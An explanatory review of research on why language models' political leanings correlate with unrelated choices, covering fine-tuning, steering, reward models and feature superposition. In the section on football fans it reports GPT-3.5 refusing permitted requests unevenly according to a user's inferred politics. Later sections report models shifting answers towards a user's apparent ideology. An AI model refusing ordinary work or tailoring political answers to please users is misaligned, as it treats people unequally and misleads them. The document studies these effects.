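# Why a language model's political stance can correlate with unrelated choices

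## What it means for a political stance to correlate with an unrelated choice

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning answers that dealt only with economics. When they then asked the model about physical directions, it chose "right" over "left" and "starboard" over "port" more often than before. The share of starboard answers rose from 47 to 58 per cent.

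A language model's political stance is the way its answers lean on matters such as taxation or policing. An unrelated choice is one with no evident political content, such as where to go on holiday, which song to play on a long drive, or which way to turn at a fork. When the two vary together, the model has a latent concept correlation, which is a statistical link between two concepts that can't be inferred from their definitions. Some of these links, such as the one between country music and conservatism, won't surprise anyone who knows American culture, but they still don't follow from the definitions. The practical worry is that training a model to answer finance questions could also change what it recommends about criminal justice, which the firm training it has no obvious reason to check.

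### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two adjustments: an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block works on each token separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the step, leaving out some rescaling, as a plain sum:

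new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and uses them to pick the next token. The weights, the numbers the model learned in training, determine how it does this.

The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. It has 3,072 entries in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, and 8,192 in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download the weights and look at the activations directly. Because each layer adds to the numbers in the list instead of replacing them, information that enters early can still affect an answer many layers later.

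### Features, directions and the angle between them

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents internally, such as being in French or being a complaint. A feature often corresponds to a direction, which is a vector in activation space along which the property increases. In older word models, for example, adding a male-to-female vector to the vector for "king" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". In the simplest formal version, set out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), a hidden state is the sum of the vectors for all the concepts it encodes. To read one feature, a researcher measures how far the activation lies along that feature's direction. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), if the property does not come in degrees, this distance is best taken as the strength of the evidence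 that the property is present.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found directions for sentiment, truthfulness and liberal versus conservative perspective. Not every feature is a direction, though, and the survey also lists studies in which models laid out the days of the week in a circle. Lee, Canby and colleagues argue that a claim about a direction has a clear meaning only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. The phrase "the model's political direction" is therefore always shorthand for a direction specified by all four.

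Cosine similarity, or alignment, measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), multiplying the matching entries and adding gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24 / (5×5) = 0.96, and the directions are nearly the same. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at a right angle. The cosine of (3, 4) and (−3, −4) is −1 because they point in opposite directions.

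The angle matters because it determines how much one feature disturbs the reading of another. Suppose a hidden state contains an amount *a* of one feature and an amount *b* of a second, both directions have length 1, and the cosine between them is *c*. Reading along the first direction then gives

*a* + *b* × *c*

If *c* is 0, the second feature doesn't affect the reading of the first. If *c* is 0.3, each unit of the second feature adds 0.3 to the apparent strength of the first, and this added amount is called interference. Some interference is unavoidable when a model stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, because the features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

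Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately, because chance alone would produce it. Lee and colleagues describe how this observation weakened earlier claims that models represent certain concepts separately. A cosine of 0.3 would be far larger than random directions typically give. But real activations tend to bunch together, so a careful researcher measures the baseline in the model itself.

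Many of these concepts come in opposing pairs. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, represent such a pair as a direction called a semantic axis. They build each axis from ten pairs of antonyms, such as good and bad or great and terrible. They subtract the negative word's vector from the positive word's vector in each pair, then average the ten differences. Someone could build a conservative–liberal axis the same way and measure its cosine similarity with an axis running from country music to hip-hop.

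### Tools for reading and changing a model

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a property, such as whether the author of a passage is conservative. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but Zhang and colleagues stress that the model may not use it. Accuracy also depends on how the researcher defines the property. In a model trained on the board game Othello, probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, and accuracy rose to 99 per cent when researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead.

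Probes need labels chosen beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't, so *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) classes it as an unsupervised method. An SAE is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, which usually has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation has numbers. Its training penalises reconstruction errors, and it also penalises total feature activity so that most entries stay at zero for any given text. Researchers then work out what an entry stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. The reconstruction is usually imperfect, so the dictionary can miss part of what the model computes.

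Steering changes a model's output by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. The new hidden state is the old one plus α times the direction, where α sets the strength. Spillover is the change that steering along one concept causes in a judgment about another. In Kozlowski and Boutyline's illustration, steering the word "piano" towards "beautiful" also makes the model more likely to call a piano soft.

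In ablation, a researcher removes a direction, a feature or a neuron (a single unit of a feed-forward block) by setting it to zero or to its average, and sees what stops working. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which researchers zeroed the neurons that responded selectively to Chinese, and the model switched to English. Patching is a similar method that puts in an activation from somewhere else. When another team patched a male representation into a model's description of a patient, "Ms." became "Mr.", and the model's answer on whether the patient was at risk of depression changed from yes to no, although the team had not changed the medical question.

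Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small, specific dataset. Its effects last because it changes the weights, whereas steering and ablation affect only the run in which they are used. Graham and colleagues used 50 to 200 examples per dataset and made four passes through each. When fine-tuning on one narrow subject shifts a model's political lean on many others, they call it ideological generalisation. A persona is the character or point of view a model adopts, either because a prompt tells it to or because it infers the character from data.

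### Across what?

Two things correlate when, across a set of many cases, more of one tends to go with more (or less) of the other. A single model that favours lower taxes and recommends country music is only one case, so it doesn't establish a correlation. Reports that "right-leaning models prefer X" often don't specify the set, which could be any of four quite different ones.

The most obvious set consists of different models. Suppose someone gives forty of them a political questionnaire and counts how often each recommends a beach holiday. A correlation would show that the two traits go together in the models that companies build, but not why, because the models also differ in training data, size and how they handle requests for an opinion. The effective sample is also smaller than forty, because many models share training text or descend from a common parent model. Earlier studies that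 Graham and colleagues cite found that most models lean left, which leaves little political variation to correlate with anything else.

Giving one model many prompts or personas removes the differences between models, since the weights stay the same. A researcher might tell the model that it is a retired farmer in Alabama, then a student in Oregon, and record its policy views and tastes each time. A correlation here shows that the model has learned which tastes go with which politics and can reproduce the pattern when prompted. But the persona description may supply both the political views and the tastes, and the model's default answers may not show the same correlation. Personas can also affect answers unevenly. When Graham and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that it was an economist who stressed market efficiency, its tone changed a great deal, but its ideology changed less coherently.

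A researcher who fine-tunes several versions of one model controls how their training differs. All versions start from the same weights, so if a right-trained and a left-trained version consistently disagree about holidays, the difference in training data is the likely cause. How the data caused the disagreement remains unclear, because fine-tuning can alter tone, coherence and readiness to state opinions along with politics. Comparing a single version with the original is even riskier, as Terry (2026) shows in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*. Terry trained one version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states, expecting the first to become conservative and the second liberal. Both moved away from the original in much the same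 way, with no clear partisan tilt. Both showed the same increase in support for the right to bear arms, which would have looked like Southern politics if Terry had trained only the Southern version.

Comparing different strengths of steering gives the most controlled set of cases, because the model, weights and prompt stay fixed and only the amount of one added direction varies. If the model answers "starboard" steadily more often as a researcher adds more of a conservative direction, something in that direction affects the choice. It may not be conservatism, since a direction built from conservative and liberal texts may also carry region, formality or mood. Strong steering can also make answers incoherent, so Kozlowski and Boutyline used a vector one third as long as the hidden state, which changed the answers but kept them coherent. A response to steering also doesn't prove that the model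 relies on the same direction when it answers an ordinary question.

A correlation can hold across one of these sets and fail across another. Graham and colleagues put five of their right-leaning economics examples into GPT-4.1's prompt instead of training on them, and also used GPT-4.1 to score the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). On new economics questions, the prompted model moved right by 0.21, close to the fine-tuned version's 0.26. On criminal justice, the fine-tuned version moved right by about 0.3, while the prompted one moved slightly left. Someone who tested only prompts would have concluded that right-leaning views on economics and crime were uncorrelated in this model.

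### Candidate explanations

Several accounts could explain a correlation of this kind, and more than one may be true of the same case.

- The two choices go together in the training text, so the model represents them with overlapping features, and whatever moves one moves the other.
- The model infers a type of person from its prompt or its training data and answers every question as that person would.
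- The link is only between words, such as "right" in politics and "right" at a fork in the road.
- Training loosened the model's answers in general, so that they drift on many subjects at once.
- The correlation is a product of the measurement, for instance of the order in which the questions list their options.

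## How models learn which tastes go with which politics

### Lattes, horoscopes and country music

American liberals and conservatives differ in their tastes as well as in the policies they support. *Why do liberals drink lattes?* (DellaPosta, Shi and Macy, 2015) tries to explain why, using data from the General Social Survey. Liberals in the survey preferred blues, reggae, jazz and new age music, while conservatives preferred gospel and country. Conservatives were more likely to feel that a child could have made a piece of modern art. Liberals were more likely to read horoscopes, even though conservatives were more likely to think people trust science too much. In all, the survey contained 14,436 statistically significant lifestyle correlations.

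A liking for foreign things could explain why liberals favor lattes and Volvos, but not why they favor home-grown New Age spirituality. Age, schooling, class and ethnicity may shape both taste and politics, but much of the correlation between them remained when DellaPosta and colleagues added such traits to their statistical models. Macy's more basic objection, which the NYU Center for Data Science reported from a talk, was that the usual regressions assume survey respondents are independent of each other, which is false if friends copy each other.

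DellaPosta and colleagues explain these correlations mainly as the result of copying. People tend to mix with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily, and they pick up opinions from the people they mix with. Suppose two neighbours agree about taxes. They talk more as a result, and one takes up the other's taste in coffee. That gives them more in common, so they talk even more. When the researchers simulated a population of agents that behaved this way, the agents sorted themselves into camps that agreed on many opinions with no intrinsic connection. If demographic background also influenced the agents' opinions, even a tiny influence grew into a large divide. The simulation shows that homophily and influence are enough to produce such correlations, but it can't show that they produced the American ones, because the survey has almost no information about respondents' friends.

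The study also didn't establish that liberals drink more lattes. Mutz and Rao (2018), in *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes*, tested this with a representative survey that included about 1,050 American coffee drinkers. Sixteen per cent of liberals preferred a latte, against 9 per cent of conservatives. Mutz and Rao then tested four explanations, one at a time: the number of Starbucks shops in the respondent's postal area, income, gender, and nationalism, which they measured with three questions about whether American culture and people are superior. All four predicted latte drinking. Adjusting for any of the first three left the coefficient for ideology at 0.08, but adjusting for nationalism cut it to 0.01, which is consistent with the explanation that conservatives avoid lattes because the word sounds foreign.

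This challenges the idea that the tie is arbitrary, although it covers only one of thousands of correlations. Nationalism also overlaps so much with conservatism that controlling for it removes part of what "conservative" means. Both accounts could easily be true, since a slight dislike of foreign names might create a small correlation that social influence then enlarges.

A single taste reveals little about a person's politics. In a group with equal numbers of liberal and conservative coffee drinkers, learning that someone prefers lattes raises the chance that they are liberal from 50 to 64 per cent. Learning that they don't lowers it only to 48 per cent.

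### From people's habits to a model's predictions

A language model learns which tastes go with which politics from text alone, without needing anyone to label a writer's politics. Training adjusts its weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. If a writer who has just praised a country singer is somewhat more likely to go on to defend gun ownership, a model that has learned this correlation will predict the rest of the post slightly better than one that hasn't.

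Training text also includes comments about the link between tastes and politics. A 2004 television advertisement mocked the "latte-drinking, sushi-eating, Volvo-driving" followers of the Democratic candidate Howard Dean, and by 2017, according to Mutz and Rao, the phrase "latte liberal" appeared on social media about once a minute. A model could therefore learn a much stronger association than the difference between 16 and 9 per cent would suggest.

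Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested how much models have learned about these associations. They took 22,265 arguments from Debate.org, written by 3,511 self-declared Republicans or Democrats. From Reddit, they took recent comments by about 2,000 users who were well received in either a conservative or a Democratic forum, excluding comments from those two forums. They then asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B which party each author favoured and how confident the model was, from 1 to 5.

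They scored the answers with macro F1, which rewards a model both for finding the members of each party and for not mislabelling the others. Guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1. On single texts, GPT-4o scored 0.647 for Debate.org and 0.624 for Reddit, compared with 0.612 and 0.579 for the best of the older classifiers. GPT-4o's lead was modest, but it had only a prompt, whereas the older classifiers had learned from labelled examples. Llama scored 0.534 on Reddit, which was worse than the best older classifier.

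Combining several texts by the same author helped far more, because many cues that are nearly useless alone can together produce a fairly good guess. Lee, Kim and colleagues kept only the texts on which the model was most confident and took a majority vote. Using only texts outside the politics category, GPT-4o reached 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit, where it had reached 0.606 with single texts.

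"Outside the politics category" is a loose standard because it includes arguments about religion and the minimum wage. Religion texts on Debate.org revealed their writers' politics nearly as well as political texts did (0.742 against 0.750). Texts about sports, music, fashion and films, which are closer to the unrelated choices discussed here, revealed less. However, accuracy held up when the team repeated the analysis without texts that a classifier had flagged as political.

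Some of the revealing words were cultural. GPT-4o was especially confident about texts that contained "Tesla" in discussions of cars, "boomer" in entertainment and "Taylor Swift" in music. Democrats used "Taylor Swift" more often than Republicans did, so a simple word count would have shown that difference. But GPT-4o was also confident about texts containing "abortion" and "minimum wage", which both parties used about equally, so it must also have drawn on the surrounding words. Because the measure averages the model's confidence over all texts that contain a word, it doesn't prove that the word itself caused the confidence. Deleting "Tesla" from the texts and prompting the model again would test that.

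### Rebuilding an election from biographies

If a model has learned how politics varies with the rest of a person's life, it should be able to work in the other direction and predict votes from a description. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, tried this on the Czech parliamentary election of 2021. They turned 3,880 survey respondents into short first-person descriptions in Czech, with age, education, district, household income and six other facts, two of them attitudes: how respondents rated their living standard and how interested they were in politics. Each description ended with an unfinished sentence about how the person had voted. Four OpenAI models filled in a probability of having voted at all and a probability for each party. The researchers multiplied the two to get each person's contribution to a party's total:

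weight for a party = chance of voting × chance of choosing that party

The best models missed the official vote shares by about 2.5 percentage points per party on average, which is comparable to good pre-election polls. This is less impressive than it sounds, because all four models had training data from after the election. When the team asked GPT-4.1 for the result directly, without any biographies, its error was only 0.5 points, so its training data evidently included the result.

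The pattern across biographies is better evidence. In GPT-4o's answers, descriptions that made a vote for SPOLU more likely also tended to make a vote for PirSTAN more likely, with a correlation of 0.76. These were the two coalitions opposed to the prime minister, Andrej Babiš, whose party, ANO, correlated with the nationalist SPD (0.65) and the Communists (0.53). ANO and PirSTAN had a correlation of −0.81, partly because the shares must add up to 100 per cent, so a gain for one party is a loss for others. A model couldn't produce these groupings by remembering only the national result, though it might by remembering newspaper articles about who votes for whom. That doesn't weaken the evidence here, because such articles are one way a model learns these associations.

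Neruda and colleagues call elections an easy case, because journalists write a lot about which groups vote for which parties. They have written much less about which groups prefer beach holidays. How well a model knows political demographics is therefore a poor guide to how well it knows which everyday tastes go with which politics.

### What a football team did to GPT-3.5

A model that can guess someone's politics when asked doesn't necessarily use that guess otherwise. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) was an early test of whether it does. The study looked at when GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, refused a request, either by declining it or by steering away from it.

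In each conversation, a user introduced themselves, for instance as a Minnesota Vikings fan from the Midwest, and then made a sensitive request. Some requests were for restricted information, such as how people cheat in tests, and others were for a left-wing or right-wing argument. The team kept only requests that the model refused for some users and not for others. They sent more than 225,000 requests and had GPT-4o label the replies.

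When the introduction stated an ideology, the model was more likely to refuse requests that went against it. It refused 44 per cent of right-leaning requests from conservatives and 76 per cent of those from liberals. It refused 68 per cent of left-leaning requests from conservatives and 40 per cent of those from liberals.

To see whether other introductions worked like a stated ideology, Li and colleagues compared whole patterns of refusal. For each user they listed the refusal rate on every request, then calculated

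guardrail conservatism = correlation with conservatives' refusals − correlation with liberals' refusals

Researchers measured how closely a model's refusals of a user's requests matched its refusals of a declared conservative's, with a positive value meaning that they were similar. They did this for fans of every team in the National Football League (NFL) and compared the results with a poll of how each team's real fans lean politically. The correlation was 0.42. The model treated fans of the Dallas Cowboys, who are among the most conservative, much like declared conservatives.

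A correlation of 0.42 means that fans' politics accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation between teams, so most of the variation has other sources. For example, GPT-3.5 refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more than Philadelphia Eagles fans on left-leaning, right-leaning and restricted requests alike, and no guess about the user's politics would explain that.

Region is another possible cause, because ChatGPT wrote the introductions, only five for each team, and they could mention where the fan came from. Cities with two teams offer a partial check. In Los Angeles, Rams fans are more Republican than Chargers fans (47 against 41 per cent of those who identify with a party), and the model treated them as more conservative. In New York, Jets and Giants fans hardly differ in politics, and the model treated them alike. Both cases are consistent with the model having learned something about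 the fans and not just the city, but two cities are very few. Terry's fine-tuning on Southern sports teams produced no clear partisan tilt, so a link between taste and politics that affects how a model treats a user may not appear when training changes the model's own tastes.

### How far newer models follow a user's cues

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of ten newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.6 27B. The test covered ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, and the researchers scored each answer on a five-point scale from one side of the issue to the other. The paper uses "ideological mimicry" to mean a shift in a model's answer towards the position that a user's message suggests.

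Researchers wrote pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and the models' answers differed by 0.74 points on average. Changing the terms moved the answer to the opposite side of the issue in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for the three closed models. The terms aren't perfect synonyms, so part of the shift may be a response to their meaning rather than to who tends to use them.

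In the last part of the study, the team put a user biography before neutral survey questions and varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. Liberal and conservative biographies moved answers in opposite directions, and the gap between the two sets of answers ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. In the open-weight models, stated ideology explained between 12 and 37 per cent of the variation left after accounting for the other factors. Race, gender, age and education each explained less than 2 per cent in all of those models.

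Weak cues should therefore have small effects, as the latte figures illustrate. Suppose Qwen placed its answer between its "liberal user" and "conservative user" answers according to how likely the user is to be each. With no information about the user, its answer would be halfway between them. A latte drinker is liberal with a probability of 64 per cent, so the answer would move towards the liberal end by 14 per cent of the 1.48-point gap, or about 0.2 points. For Claude Haiku 5.5 the shift would be less than 0.1 points. Nobody would notice such a shift in a single conversation, and a researcher would need a great many answers to detect it. If a study reports that one innocuous detail shifts a model's political answers by a whole point, something besides an inference about the user is probably contributing.

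The comparison may still understate the effect of weak cues on their own. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues combined the attributes within a biography, and once a user has said they are conservative, their age adds little information about their politics. The football fans in the older study had not stated an ideology, so the team they supported could matter more.

Real users also leave many cues over months of conversation. A Princeton group measured the combined effect of these cues in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In the last days before the November 2026 midterms, 160 users in five states asked ChatGPT the same questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the administration, election news and how to vote. Two AI judges from different companies rated each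 answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on.

With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The group asked each question twice under each setting, which let it subtract the normal variation in ChatGPT's answers. The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, and the differences seemed to lie in what the answers emphasised.

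These results are preliminary, and the average is small. The audit shows that personal history changes political answers in ordinary use, but it doesn't separate the effect of nonpolitical cues, such as a mention of country music, from that of explicit ones, such as a mention of voting Republican. Some participants had presumably told ChatGPT their politics outright, and their stored conversations would include that.

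### Truthfulness training and a lean to the left

A model can pick up a tie between politics and something else from later training as well as from text. After the first round of training, developers usually train a model further towards answers that people prefer. Many use a reward model, a second network that scores each answer. If the reward model scores left-leaning statements higher, a model trained to get high scores can drift left even though nobody intended it.

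In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. They then scored the statements with three published reward models. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

Those reward models had learned from people's preferences, which could themselves be political, so the team trained new ones only on true and false statements. They used four datasets: facts about people and places from Wikipedia, school science, questions that often lead models into common errors, and obvious truths and falsehoods written by AI. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, on each dataset, for twelve models in all. Eleven of the twelve gave higher scores to the left-leaning statements,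 and the gap was usually wider in the larger models.

Fulay and colleagues checked whether the facts themselves were political by searching the datasets for political keywords and reading the examples that matched. About 2 per cent of one dataset and less than 1 per cent of the others had some political content. The political examples included 35 science questions about climate change. A second search with GPT-3.5, on 1,000 examples from each dataset, also found very little. Before training, the researchers removed the political examples they had found, so the results come from the cleaned data.

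The lean could also come from style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a reward model could learn to penalise those words. One test of this used a very simple model that looks only at runs of three words. It showed a similar lean on the AI-written facts, so style may well explain the result for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relation to those of the full models.

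In the remaining case, training models on truth also shifted their political preferences, though the two have no evident connection. An overlap between the model's features for "true" and "left-leaning" would explain this, but the lean varied by topic. The truth-trained models favoured the left most strongly on labour unions, and favoured the right on taxation and the death penalty. If truth overlapped with a single left–right direction and nothing else affected the results, every topic should have leaned the same way. Separate associations between truth and particular positions fit the results better. The evidence is also weaker because a language model wrote the political statements and may have made one side sound more factual.

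Any further training might also have shifted the scores. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning often moved models' results on political questionnaires, and that it made no difference whether the training data had political content. In Mistral, the shift was significant for every dataset. Random drift would be unlikely to go left in eleven of twelve cases, but the cases aren't independent, because they all use Pythia models and only four datasets. Training the same models on arbitrary preferences, such as for statements with an even number of words, would show how much of the lean depends on truth.

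Later work gives some reason to look at the starting model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, trained with identical preference data and settings. The Llama-based models ranked words about freedom and success higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about love and friendship lower. The original models already differed in this way before any preference training. These values aren't left and right, but the result shows that a reward model can inherit associations from its base model. The truth-trained models could likewise have inherited associations from Pythia.

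Pythia's training text leaned left. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) had language models classify samples from six training datasets. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six, by 2.55 to 1 in Pythia's. Two datasets used in later stages of training another model, OLMo 3, had higher ratios, about 6.3 and 4.5 to 1, but contained less political content overall.

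Across eight policy issues, the stances in a dataset and the stances of the model trained on it had an average correlation of 0.88. This is weaker evidence of causation than it seems, because the stances in the datasets for the first stage of training had a correlation of 0.96 with each other. A model's stances would therefore probably match another model's data nearly as well as its own. For Pythia, the correlation was 0.66, with a margin of error that included zero.

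Researchers disagree about when the lean appears. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites earlier findings that models start near the political centre after the first stage of training and move left when developers train them to follow instructions. Ceron and colleagues, however, found that OLMo 3 leaned the same way before and after that step. Both findings can be right, because a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions answers questionnaires erratically. Its answers partly cancel out, which can make a real lean look like a position near the centre.

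Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the later training must push models left. Harmlessness, as developers define it, emphasises avoiding harm and being fair, which liberals stress, and gives little weight to loyalty, authority or sanctity, which conservatives value more. Honesty means siding with scientific consensus, for example on climate change, where denial is more common on the far right. Hagendorff does not test this experimentally, and the argument explains a lean on climate better than one on labour unions, where there is no comparable consensus. The claim that honesty must push models left is also too strong, because reward models trained only on facts leaned right on taxes.

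## How correlated concepts come to overlap inside a network

A model can learn from its training text to associate country music with conservatism, but the text doesn't determine how close the two features' directions are, and so how much the features interfere. Researchers have studied this mostly in very small networks, where they can choose the features and inspect every direction after training.

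### More features than dimensions

A space with *m* dimensions holds at most *m* directions that are all at right angles to one another. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 numbers per token, yet its vocabulary alone has more than 128,000 tokens. A network usually makes better predictions if it keeps all its features and lets them overlap a little than if it drops most of them to keep the rest apart. Most features are inactive on any given text, so a little overlap rarely causes trouble.

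The overlap that lack of room forces on a network is small. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a lower limit for it. If *d* features share *m* dimensions and every direction has length 1, then the largest cosine between any two of them, ignoring its sign, is at least

√( (*d* − *m*) / (*m* × (*d* − 1)) )

For 128,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, this comes to about 0.015. Real models seem to roughly follow this geometry. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied the vectors that four families of open models use to score each possible next token, and found that the average squared overlap between them fell roughly in inverse proportion to the models' width.

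A cosine of 0.3 between two concepts is therefore about twenty times the overlap that a shortage of dimensions requires, so it needs some other explanation. Small overlaps can still add up. If a hundred active features each shift a reading by 0.015, up or down at random, the total shift is typically around 0.15.

### What one reading picks up from the others

The standard toy network takes a list of feature values *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, multiplies each by its direction, and adds the results to get a hidden state *h*. It then tries to recover every value from *h*. To read feature *i*, it takes the inner product of *h* with that feature's own direction *w*ᵢ, which means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. Since *h* is a sum, the inner product splits into one term for each feature. The term for feature *i* itself is its value times the squared length of its direction, and all the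 other terms are interference:

*f̂*ᵢ = σ( ‖*w*ᵢ‖² *f*ᵢ + Σⱼ ⟨*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ⟩ *f*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ )

Here *f̂*ᵢ is the recovered value, and the sum runs over every feature *j* other than *i*. The term ⟨*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ⟩ is the inner product of two directions, which equals the cosine of the angle between them if both have length 1. The bias *b*ᵢ is a learned constant. The function σ is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

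Suppose two features are represented by directions of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), so their cosine is 0.5. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the hidden state is (1, 0), and the reading for the second feature is 0.5 although that feature is absent. A bias of −0.5 brings this reading down to zero. When neither feature is active, the bias alone would make the reading −0.5, and the ReLU raises it to zero.

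| Active features | Second feature reads | After the bias and ReLU | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

The bias makes the network output only half the second feature's true strength when that feature appears alone. When both features are active, the leak from the first exactly cancels the bias. If the second feature appears 100 times, 90 of them alongside the first, the network gets its strength right 90 times. If the two were unrelated and the first was active only 5 per cent of the time, the network would get it right about 5 times in 100. Training therefore puts much less pressure on the network to remove a leak between features that usually occur together.

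Representing the two features at right angles would give the correct answer in every row, and a network can do this when it has two dimensions and only two features. That may change when it has to fit other features into the same space.

### Right angles, or side by side?

Elhage, Hume and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, gave the first systematic answer in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained small networks to store made-up pairs of features. The two features in a pair were always active or inactive together, but their strengths varied separately. When a network stored two pairs in two dimensions, the directions for the features in each pair ended up at right angles. Adding a third pair left no room for this, and the paired features ended up side by side.

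Interference does harm only when it disturbs a reading that matters. Features that are always active together would disturb each other every time, so the network places them at right angles. Features that never occur together are much easier to pack. A network can point them in opposite directions, so that when one is active the other reads −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. Even unrelated features can share a line this way if they are rare. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the method fails only when both features are active. If each is independently active 5 per cent of the time, that happens on average once in 400 inputs.

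When Elhage and colleagues made their paired features active more often, the network began to merge the pairs, storing the two features' combined strength but not the difference between them. No pair merged when features were active less than about 5 per cent of the time, and all three merged when features were active between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. In a larger network, with two groups of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the features within each group were again nearly at right angles.

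If that were the only effect, it would count against the shared-feature explanation of political correlations. Country music and conservatism are correlated, so a model with enough dimensions would represent them at right angles, and activating one would not activate the other.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that made-up pairs give the wrong impression of real text. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the". Each of about 1.6 million training examples recorded only which of these words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The team trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds it, using the readout formula above. Words that appeared together ended up close together,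 and the interference between them often improved the reconstruction.

### Why interference can help

If two words always occur together, a network could give each its own direction of length 1, at right angles to the other, and read both perfectly. It could also give both the same direction, with a squared length of ½. Each word then contributes ½ to its own reading and ½ to the other's, so both still read 1 when present. This uses one dimension instead of two, and the squared weights add up to 1 instead of 2.

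The general argument of Prieto and colleagues starts from the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of features varies together. If the words in a text vary along only a few independent themes, such as the season or a sport, then this table has low rank, which means that a few patterns account for all of it. When there are no more patterns than dimensions, a linear network can store the themes and rebuild every word from them. Once the averages have been subtracted, the interference in the reading of feature *i* is then

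(1 − ‖*w*ᵢ‖²) *f*ᵢ

That is the part of the signal that the feature's own short direction does not supply. The squared weights of this solution add up to *m*, the number of dimensions. A network that filters out interference needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so its squared weights add up to roughly *d*, the number of features. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the second sum is about ten times the first.

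Two conditions push training towards representing correlated concepts with overlap. One is a tight bottleneck, meaning far fewer dimensions than features. The other is weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the experiments, the autoencoder with 200 dimensions grouped words into clear clusters, such as verbs, sports and proper names. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay brought them back.

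Liu and colleagues found that weight decay reduced superposition in their toy network, but its features were independent of each other. Overlap therefore couldn't improve the reading of any feature, and shrinking the weights just made the network drop its rarer features. When features are correlated, smaller weights can still give accurate readings because the signal that leaks in from overlapping features makes up for the weaker signal from the feature itself.

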